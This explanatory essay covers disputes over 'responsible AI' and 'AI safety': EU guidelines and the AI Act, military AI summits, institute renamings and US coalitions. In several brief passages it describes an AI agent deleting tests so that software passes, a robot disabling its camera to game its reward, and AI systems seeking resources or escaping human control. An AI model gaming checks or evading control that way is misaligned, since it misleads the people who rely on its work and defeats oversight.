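### What 84 guidelines had in common

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, examined how far these documents agreed. They used four web pages that collected such texts, searched Google for phrases like "AI principles" and "ethical AI", and followed up references, continuing until 23 April 2019. They found 84 documents, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. One researcher tagged the relevant passages, and two then sorted the tags into eleven principles.

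No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half: transparency (73 documents), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence, or avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47).

These counts make the agreement look closer than it was, because each principle covers many different words. A company that promised to remove bias from its data counts towards "justice and fairness", and so does a campaign group that demanded a right to appeal against computer decisions. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. To achieve transparency, for example, data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits, while companies tended to propose technical solutions. Some recommendations also conflicted. Developers can reduce bias by collecting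 more data about more people, but privacy requires giving people more control over their data.

"Responsible AI" was an especially loose term. Many guidelines used it, but few defined responsibility, and they differed on whether it lay with developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. A hospital and the company that sold it a faulty diagnostic system could both have endorsed responsible AI and still blamed each other.

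### The European Union's missing red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 of them came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM, three more came from industry associations, and only four were experts in ethics.

One of the four was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed a list that included researching autonomous weapons, scoring citizens as in China, automatically identifying people by their faces, and concealing that a system is AI.

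Industry members objected to the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appeared in the final text of April 2019. It instead described "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh up and document. Metzinger (2019) replied in slides for the European Parliament that sometimes no trade-off is ethically acceptable.

Anyone can check that the words are missing, but this account comes mostly from Metzinger and from Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, who were both on the losing side. Pachl blamed Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, who declined to comment.

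At least one cut came from academics rather than industry. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, including AI systems that might escape human control or become conscious. Two other academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave if it stayed, an early instance of the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The group reduced the section to a footnote and added that "many others consider this unrealistic". Nobody seems to have left over the section's removal.

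Metzinger accused companies of "ethics washing", by which he meant joining debates about ethics to delay or prevent legislation. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment. The two had worked together on text that the group did not use. In an opinion article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger also called the central term, trustworthy AI, "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

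Yet in the same article he called the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. In an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), he said the basic European idea was exactly right: Europe had already lost parts of the technology race to the United States and China, but might catch up by selling AI that people could trust. The guidelines were also more concrete than earlier codes, for instance in telling developers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before building it. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019) praised the guidelines as the work of people "from all types of backgrounds" and looked forward to testing them in practice.

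A better defence of the compromise emerged later. Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that the Commission was not planning a new law on AI in 2018. It changed course partly because the expert group pointed out gaps in existing law, and partly because civil society groups wanted binding duties and some companies wanted legal certainty. Smuha coordinated the group's work for the Commission, and so is not a neutral witness, but the timing fits, since the Commission outlined a possible law in February 2020 and proposed one in April 2021. Two of the group's ethicists still complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the 2020 outline was too vague.

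Metzinger may have been right about some delay, since the group had suspended its discussion of legislation for months to finish the guidelines. But talking about ethics did not prevent a law, if that was what companies hoped.

BEUC later walked out of the Commission's expert group on sustainable finance, but in 2019 it stayed in this one. Pachl's next task there was to help draft recommendations on regulation, so she still had something to gain by staying.

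### A law made of lists

The EU's legislators avoided having to decide what "trustworthy" means by basing the AI Act's duties on lists. The Act, which they adopted in 2024, names trustworthy AI as an aim, and its *Recital 27* cites seven principles from the 2019 guidelines but describes them as non-binding.

One list contains prohibited practices, such as manipulating people in harmful ways, scoring them by their social behaviour, and scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. Others cover high-risk uses, such as hiring, detecting exam fraud, and AI built into toys or medical devices. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. These duties apply whether or not anyone thinks the software is trustworthy. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of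 a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Most of Metzinger and Bergmann's red lines came back in some form in the EU AI Act, which bans social scoring, restricts facial recognition, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. The Act does not cover military AI, including autonomous weapons.

The term "trustworthy AI" had let governments avoid saying what the police could do with the technology, but the lists forced them to choose. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Agence Europe, *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*). Parliament wanted wide bans on surveillance, but many national governments did not. For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) obtained minutes of the ambassadors' closed meetings, which show who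 objected to what.

| Practice | What Parliament wanted | Governments that objected | What the Act does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition in public | A complete ban | France, Italy, Hungary, Greece and others sought wider police or border exceptions | Bans it, but lets police use it where "strictly necessary" for 16 listed crimes |
| Emotion recognition | A ban at work, in education, by police and at borders | Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia | Bans it only at work and in education |
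| Predicting who will commit crimes | A ban | Spain, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland | Bans some uses and allows others with human oversight |

Eighty organisations had campaigned for the facial recognition ban. According to EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023), this ban and the other biometric bans passed in separate votes, by margins of 38 to 94. The centre-right European People's Party tried and failed to add exceptions at the last minute. Germany and Austria opposed the wide police powers that most governments wanted. Biometric Update reported that DIGITALEUROPE had warned that a broad ban could stop investigators from using the technology against child sexual abuse.

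France insisted on exempting national security "at all costs", and eight other governments backed it. The exemption could let the police avoid the Act's limits on surveillance altogether. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects the exemptions to matter little, because an exception in the Act does not make a practice lawful and national constitutions still apply. Belgium had made much the same point about its cloning treaty. The point is legally correct, but people under surveillance may have to go to court to get the protection those other laws provide.

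The list of high-risk uses is also weak because companies can decide for themselves whether their product belongs on it. Parliament's legal service criticised this as leaving them "a high level of subjectivity".

### What the EU postponed and what it banned in 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That summer the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the amendment postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

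The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justifies the amendment on the grounds that the technical standards and national bodies needed to apply the rules were late. This was a real problem, since companies would have had to comply before they knew which tests to use. But the amendment was also part of a wider drive to cut regulation, which European leaders launched in November 2024 to make the EU more competitive.

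The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component" of a product, a role that can make an AI system high-risk. The old wording left companies unsure what qualified. Under the new wording, an AI feature has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Features meant only for convenience or efficiency do not count. The new definition is clearer, but it relies heavily on what the provider says a feature is for.

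At the same time, the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the Council and Parliament added the ban in March 2026. It was not in the Commission's proposal. Between the proposal and the addition, there was a scandal over such images from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

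Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and the Left accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. Several groups to their right thought the package simplified too little. The report mentions no group that opposed the new ban, and the Greens and the Left welcomed it. The people who wanted stricter rules accepted a narrow ban even while they were losing on the rest, whereas in the cloning talks supporters of a total ban had blocked a narrow one that almost everybody wanted.

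### Three summits on military AI

Governments have also used "responsible AI" for the military systems that the AI Act leaves out. They have held three international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) and agreed on a non-binding text at each.

The first REAIM summit took place in The Hague in February 2023. Its "call to action" stressed the need to put the responsible use of military AI higher on the political agenda (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). That was easy to accept, and 57 states did, including the United States and China, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*.

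The text from the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, was more specific. It called for human control over all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Humans not AI should control nuclear weapons* (2024). RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, also highlights its points on legal reviews and data governance. South Korea's foreign ministry counted 61 endorsing states, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). The United States was among them, but China was not.

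The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed its declaration at the time, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. More joined later, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 countries. Neither the United States nor China is among them.

Endorsement therefore did not simply fall as the texts became more specific. It rose slightly in 2024, when the text became more demanding, and fell by about a quarter in 2026, even counting the late signatures. REAIM (2026) is more specific about practical steps, recommending audit trails, training for operators and a chief responsible AI officer in each country. It is less specific in other ways, as it invites states to "consider" risk assessments and to share information voluntarily, and it dropped the clause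 on nuclear weapons.

The American refusal is especially hard to blame on the wording. The United States accepted the nuclear clause in 2024, then declined a text without it after a change of administration. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points to worsening relations between the United States and China, and between the United States and Europe over Greenland and the regulation of technology companies. The summit had also been due in 2025, and it lost some momentum in the delay. China's case fits slightly better with the idea that precise wording reduces support, since China dropped out when the text first became more demanding, but one country is weak evidence.

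### Responsible use or safe systems?

*The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025) proposes keeping the term "responsible AI" and dropping "AI safety". Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI online to millions of people, argues that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, and that what matters is how people use it. He wants to stamp out harmful uses, such as fake pornography of real people, but thinks "AI safety" wrongly locates the danger in the technology. As an example of the harm this does, he cites the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, which he thinks slowed European AI development without making anyone safer, because it wasted time on "science-fiction AI fears".

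The argument works for many harms. The same face-matching software can unlock a phone or track a protester, so it makes sense to regulate the use. The AI Act's high-risk list does this, and covers uses such as hiring and exam supervision.

A product can be unsafe because of how it was built, which is why manufacturers recall laptops whose batteries catch fire. Ng concedes that a badly built aeroplane can be unsafe even with a skilled pilot, and AI systems can have similar faults. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make some software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. A rule about responsible use would not have helped, because the programmer had a legitimate purpose and gave a reasonable instruction. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the system differently.

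EU law already covers both sources of danger. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, test them against attack and reduce "systemic risk", whatever their customers plan to do with them. The 2026 ban covers Ng's example of fake pornography, and it applies both to people who use AI to make it and to companies that sell a system that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

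"Responsible AI" can include faults in the system. The governments that endorsed the A Coruña text listed "loss of control" among the risks of military AI. Ng's version would exclude most such dangers because it places responsibility with the people who build and use applications. If Ng's version replaced "AI safety", researchers who worry about the underlying systems would need another name for their subject.

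### Definition, company cuts or politics?

Companies cut the staff who worked on these questions. Twitter dismissed most of its AI ethics team in November 2022. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team early in 2023, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, and Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year. The AI Act was not yet final, and Twitter and Microsoft were laying off thousands of other employees at the time, so the law's definitions probably had little to do with the cuts. The cuts weakened the work inside these companies but did not drive them out of the coalition. One drawback of leaving "responsible AI" undefined was that a company could keep endorsing it with fewer people working on it.

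Defining trustworthy AI did expose real conflicts. Industry resisted the red lines in 2019, and governments resisted Parliament's bans in 2023. These disputes divided the coalition but did not break it up. The opponents kept negotiating and produced a binding law, which was stronger than any voluntary guidelines could have been.

Political change explains the later losses better than definition does. The United States withdrew its support from the military texts even though their wording on the most sensitive point had not become more demanding, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules during a general campaign for deregulation. Definition still contributed to the postponement, because such detailed rules needed standards that were not ready. France fought harder than almost any other government against limits on police surveillance, but it is bound by the AI Act and endorsed the military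 text in 2026.

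## What "AI safety" has meant, and what happened when institutions narrowed it

When Andrew Ng proposed dropping the term "AI safety" in 2025, he was thinking of people who fear that AI will get out of control. By then, many others were using it to cover biased hiring software, offensive images or chatbots that harm children. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) had already compared it to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support while meaning different things by it. In 2025, Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

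### From superhuman machines to a cleaning robot

In 1960, before the term "AI safety" was in use, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) traces today's concern about human extinction from AI back to Wiener's field, cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. By the early 2010s a small group of researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, were arguing that people might be unable to control an AI much more intelligent than themselves. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so such a system might take resources that people need. Many in this group called their work AI safety.

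People disagree about whether this was the original meaning. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, writes that for most of the previous decade only a small group used the term, for largely theoretical catastrophes. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, the term used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI bill of rights, told Albergotti that academics and company trust-and-safety teams had always defined it broadly. All three accounts could be true of different people, since anyone can combine the words "AI" and "safety", so no group has a strong historical claim to own the term.

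*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set much of the field's early technical agenda. It describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (a negative side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). It has to learn which objects to throw away even though its owner cannot check every decision (scalable oversight). It should try out new ways of mopping without putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). It should also recognize that cleaning methods it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

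None of this requires a superhuman machine. Someone who feared extinction could work on reward hacking with someone who wanted a better warehouse robot and didn't have to accept the first person's predictions. Defining the subject more precisely probably attracted support in this case, because many computer scientists would have been reluctant to join a field about superintelligence. The six researchers treated fairness and privacy as separate subjects.

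### How bias, children and chips came in

The meaning widened as governments took an interest. Wang compares two American texts. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) included protection from bias and discrimination under the heading of safe and effective systems. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and its governor vetoed, dealt with models that could cause mass casualties or very large financial losses. A bank's model that unfairly turned down Black applicants for loans but could not help anyone build a weapon would be unsafe under the Blueprint, but SB 1047 would not cover it.

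President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered both kinds of danger, along with lost jobs and biosecurity. Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, like the specimens in the Californian museum, because the groups that influenced the order could work together without agreeing on a definition. Those who shared the term were not always friendly about it. At the time of the Bletchley Park summit that November, Vice President Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

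Companies mixed the meanings too. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group into its Trust and Safety team. Decisions about which ethnicities an image generator should show came to count as AI safety. In Wang's account, controls on selling advanced chips to China also became a safety measure because they limit the spread of powerful models, though the controls were mostly about competition between the US and China.

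Child protection became prominent as teenagers started confiding in chatbots. In September 2025 Congress heard testimony from the parents of a 16-year-old who had taken his own life after conversations with a chatbot. In Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Peyton Hornberger of the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI sorts AI sceptics' concerns into "two big buckets", acute harms and existential threats.

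### Should the field include every harm?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a broad meaning of the term. Their "Safety Conception" counts a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. Work on biased loan software therefore belongs as fully as work on preventing extinction. The definition still excludes some questions, such as whether a government has any right to let software decide who gets benefits. That question is about legitimacy, and the answer may not depend on harm.

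They think many researchers would accept this definition if asked, and cite *Concrete Problems* as evidence. *Concrete Problems* has a narrower aim than theirs, because it dealt with unintended harm that badly designed systems may cause and left out deliberate harm, such as fraud with a cloned voice. But their main point is that researchers often don't follow their own definition of the field in practice. Some reserve the field for catastrophes that future systems might cause, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the Catastrophic Conception. Others follow the Engineering Conception, which treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that tries to stop aircraft and power stations from hurting people.

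Harding and Kirk-Giannini pose a dilemma for the Engineering Conception. If it means only that AI safety and engineering both try to prevent harm, it adds nothing to the Safety Conception. If it means that AI safety researchers must use engineers' methods, such as listing hazards and estimating how likely each one is, it excludes work that most people consider central. Those methods are a poor way to find out whether intelligent agents in general have reasons to seek power, and a proposal to license the training of very large models is not engineering. They add that traditional safety engineering has never dealt with anything like an autonomous AI agent. The dilemma is a strong objection to defining the field as engineering, but not to borrowing engineers' methods where they work.

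They reject the Catastrophic Conception partly because most technical research in AI safety uses existing models and doesn't depend on the size of the harm. For example, a language model can produce both bomb-making instructions and hate speech because of the text its developers trained it on. If only catastrophes counted, two teams could run the same experiment and only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing AI safety.

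Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument is weaker. They imagine three research communities, one for each conception, and conclude that the one with the widest definition would prevent the most harm. But they stipulate that this community chooses projects and experts purely on merit, which nearly guarantees that conclusion. A real community with a wide name would still have to divide its money between people who expect a catastrophe and people who do not. They reply that research on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it, which they suspect it does not. A researcher who suspects that it does has a good reason to want a separate name and budget.

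### Concept creep

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) uses engineering as a baseline to measure how far the meaning of "safety" has moved. Concept creep is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of what harm-related words mean. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and deliberate aggression by a more powerful child, and now includes adults shunning a colleague. A word creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of harm, and vertically when they apply it to milder ones.

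In safety science, a system is safe if it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli find that "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to cover existential risk and systemic injustice, such as discriminatory hiring. It has also crept vertically to cover effects on mood and wellbeing, such as anxiety or dependence on a chatbot.

Counting existential risk as creep is odd, because extinction would kill people, and death is about as central to safety science as any harm. Fearnley and Habli count it because existential risk also includes the loss of human agency and autonomy. That makes part of the concept new, but not extinction, which is what most worries people like Yudkowsky. Fearnley and Habli also take their baseline from engineering in general, not from earlier uses of "AI safety". So they show convincingly how far AI researchers'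 usage is from engineers', but much less about how the term itself changed.

Fearnley and Habli deliberately do not judge whether the widening was good. A wider meaning can make developers look for more of the ways a system does harm. It could also improve safety cases, because developers would have to say which harms they mean. Safety cases are the structured arguments that companies in industries such as nuclear power write to show that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. But Fearnley and Habli also quote the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the Bletchley summit's declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". They warn, too, of safetywashing, in which a company presents a general improvement in its model as an improvement in safety. This is easier when nobody has said what safety includes.

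### Why ethics and safety researchers fell out

People who study discrimination, privacy and accountability in AI usually call their field AI ethics. The split between them and AI safety researchers was already visible in 2019, when two academics threatened to leave the European Commission's expert group over a section on long-term risks.

Many ethics researchers think that speculation about extinction takes money, talent and attention from people whom AI is harming now, who were often already badly treated. They also distrust talk of risks to "humanity" because it leaves out who gets hurt. Wang sums up Harris's challenge as "safety for whom?" Safety researchers answer that extinction would harm everyone, including the people whom ethics researchers want to protect, and could not be undone. Some also find the ethicists' demands too general to act on, because an engineer told that a model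 should be just may not know what to change. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people working on AI bias had been "very scornful of extinction risk".

Much of this depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and a definition of "safety" cannot settle that. The complaint about money also depends on whether the two kinds of work compete. They do when a regulator with ten staff has to choose what to test. But a donor who gives to prevent extinction may have no interest in loan software, in which case ending that donor's grants would not fund research on it.

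*Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls the two-camp picture a false binary and a caricature, and lists similarities as well as differences. Some of the proposed common ground is doubtful. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mentions broad support for the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, but Timnit Gebru, one of the best-known ethics researchers, and three colleagues publicly criticised the letter for dwelling on hypothetical risks.

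### How far apart they work

Roytburg and Miller also tried to measure the divide. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged relevant, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classed a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords (2,874 papers), pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords (2,959), and mixed if it matched both (609).

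Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side, compared with about half if these authors had chosen partners at random. Chains of co-authors of up to five steps linked 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

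The 83.1% is less striking than it looks, because 51% of the 4,564 authors had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller report same-side rates of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, which combine to give exactly 83.1% if the calculation has no separate group for mixed authors. So Roytburg and Miller apparently either left mixed authors out, in which case the 83.1% describes less than half of the authors, or assigned each of them to a side.

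They also describe contact between safety and ethics research as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, regardless of field.

Sorting papers by keyword may also exaggerate the gap. Ethics researchers tend to say "transparency" where safety researchers say "interpretability", and both words can refer to finding out why a model gave an answer. Roytburg and Miller also do not compare the gap with those between other fields, such as machine translation and image recognition, so it is hard to tell whether it is unusual. Still, the two groups seem to write together less than chance would predict, even though they have shared a word for years. They would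 probably lose few joint papers if they used separate names. Separate names could do more damage politically, since people who never write papers together can still support the same bill.

### New names for the narrow meaning

Critch has tried the least disruptive way of splitting the term. He calls preventing extinction "existential safety", or "x-safety", and leaves "AI safety" for safety problems of any size. The Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, adopted "existential safety" for its research fellowships and graded companies separately on existential safety and current harms in its 2025 *AI Safety Index*. Yudkowsky and others have used "AI notkilleveryoneism", a joke name with the advantage that people are unlikely to stretch it to cover fair lending.

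Neither name has replaced "AI safety" in general use. Neither seems to have driven anyone away, but this is weak evidence that splitting the term does little harm, because outsiders who never heard the new names could not have reacted to them.

The case for a sharper split became more urgent in early 2024, after Google's Gemini model produced images of America's founding fathers as Black. Critics on the right treated this as a failure of "woke AI", and Albergotti describes a fear that they would see AI safety the same way. Mike Solana, a venture capital executive who often criticises content moderation, said that people who cared about diversity were deliberately confusing it with existential risk. Yudkowsky wanted one name for "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks' AI to make fair loans. He guessed that people working on bias were broadening the term to kill efforts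 to prevent extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, more mildly suggested that people name the problem they mean, such as deepfakes.

Yudkowsky offered no evidence of a plot, and there are more ordinary explanations. By Nelson's account, people working on bias had long seen their subject as a matter of safe systems. They also had an obvious reason to want some of the attention safety was getting. Nelson also argued that the wide meaning could attract conservatives, since harm to young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and surveillance of workers all concern some people in both parties. But the complaint does identify a real drawback of the wide meaning, which is that opponents of one cause under a shared name can use that cause to discredit the others.

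### The British institute becomes the AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". This changed the institute's stated scope. Fearnley and Habli quote an earlier government description that included "biased outputs and reasoning, and systemic discrimination", along with manipulation and effects on democracy. The change in practice may have been smaller, since Nelson was already complaining a year earlier that the British had narrowed safety to technical issues with future systems.

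Most of the institute's other work continued. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, had said that its work would not change. The institute kept testing whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and its researchers still studied how well chatbots can change people's political opinions. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, which worked with the interior ministry on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, so it was still addressing the risk of losing control of AI under its new name.

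The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that had asked the government in 2023 to define AI safety broadly, objected. Michael Birtwistle, one of its directors, said he was deeply concerned that the government had cut bias out of the renamed institute's remit. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Chris Sestito, who runs the security company HiddenLayer, had a different worry. He thought rigid definitions could backfire because harms do not divide neatly into bias and content. He also feared that people would come to see safety as censorship, when it includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. But he did not expect the renaming to matter much, because he considered the earlier policies "largely ineffective anyway".

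Narrowing the term lost the British institute some goodwill among people who care about discrimination, but the institute kept its technical programme, including the part that matters most to people worried about extinction. Yudkowsky had asked for different names for different problems, and the government more or less provided them, though it dropped his own term, "safety".

### The American institute becomes a centre for standards

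The American AI Safety Institute had a wider remit. By Albergotti's account, it ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, Wired reported that the institute's parent agency had sent new instructions to its outside partners. The instructions dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills expected of partners and asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". An anonymous researcher at a partner organisation told Wired that ordinary people would end up with unfair and unsafe AI.

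In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre's new mission was to evaluate "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, look for hidden dangers in foreign models, and resist other countries' regulation of American companies. It kept making voluntary testing agreements with AI developers, and in September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

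So fairness work was no longer a priority, while tests for weapons and cyberattacks continued. Loss of control was not among the named risks, and "demonstrable" is an awkward standard for it, because preventing an AI takeover means acting before anyone can demonstrate one. People who cared mainly about extinction therefore did worse in the United States than in Britain, although both governments had replaced "safety" with something narrower.

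Lutnick's complaint about censorship fits the warning that Albergotti had reported a year earlier. The wide meaning of "AI safety" made it easy for the new administration to attack, but a narrow meaning might not have saved the name. At an international summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that policies for growth should come before safety regulation. That objection applies to tests for bioweapons as much as to tests for bias. The administration kept the tests that it could describe as national security, and would probably have done much the same if "AI safety" had only ever meant those tests.

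### Who means what in 2026

Gage's *AI Factions*, a field guide to American AI politics updated in September 2026, lists "safety" first among the words that camps use differently. Gage identifies six factions and states what four of them mean by the word.

| Faction | What it means by "safety" |
|---|---|
| AI Safety | Extinction risk |
| AI Ethics | Bias and discrimination |
| MAGA | Child safety |
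| Tech Right | Regulatory capture in disguise |

This is one observer's summary, and Gage calls the list a sampling. The last entry differs from the others because it describes a suspicion about motives. The Tech Right thinks established companies call for safety to get rules that keep out competitors. A clearer definition would probably do little to change that suspicion, but it might help a conservative parent and an extinction researcher more, since each could find out what the other wants.

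The AI Populists, another of Gage's factions, care mainly about who has power over the technology. They treat near-term harms such as surveillance and job losses both as real problems and as a way to win support for demands about wealth and power. Their aims overlap with those of ethics researchers, but the two groups may want different remedies. The AI Safety camp uses "accountability" to mean testing models, while the populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas.

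In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR from the same month, McQue (2026) also rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes "a range of competing voices and ideologies". The people pictured at the top of the guide include Gebru, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the populist strategist Steve Bannon.

People who agree on one of these meanings can still disagree about policy. Gage reports that child safety groups all want companies to be accountable, but disagree about how. Fairplay and Encode want a legal duty of care towards children and checks on users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, sees age checks as an ID checkpoint for the internet. Among people who use the term for extinction risk, Yudkowsky's allies want to shut down the development of advanced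 AI, while others regard Anthropic, which is building it, as the best hope.

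## Coalitions on AI in American politics, 2025 and 2026

People who mean different things by AI safety can still win a vote together. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

### The 99 to 1 vote

The Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey sponsored the amendment, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Blackburn, who represents Tennessee, wanted states to protect children online and to stop AI from imitating singers. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving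 cars, and hoped for a later federal law that would also speed up American AI.

The clause's opponents outside the Senate were more varied. Cantwell's side counted 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among them. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. Some Republicans were mainly defending states' rights. Parents whose children had died after online harms also lobbied against the clause.

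Opponents of the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws did not need a shared definition of AI safety, because they only wanted to delete the clause. With it gone, Tennessee could keep its law protecting singers' voices, Colorado could keep its law against discrimination by algorithms, and California could try again to regulate the largest models. Somebody who disliked Colorado's law could still vote against the moratorium to save Tennessee's. The Paris Agreement worked in a similar way, by letting each country decide its own contribution.

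The margin exaggerates the coalition's strength. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Thom Tillis was the only senator who voted to keep the ban, so even Ted Cruz, its main promoter, voted to remove it. The Democrats were united and the Republican majority was slim, so the contest had been over a handful of Republicans.

Cruz nearly won over opponents of the ban on state AI laws with a compromise. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and musicians, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. But the exemption would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Cantwell called the deal a "brand-new shield against litigation", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Blackburn backed out, citing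 problems with the wording, and Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had not.

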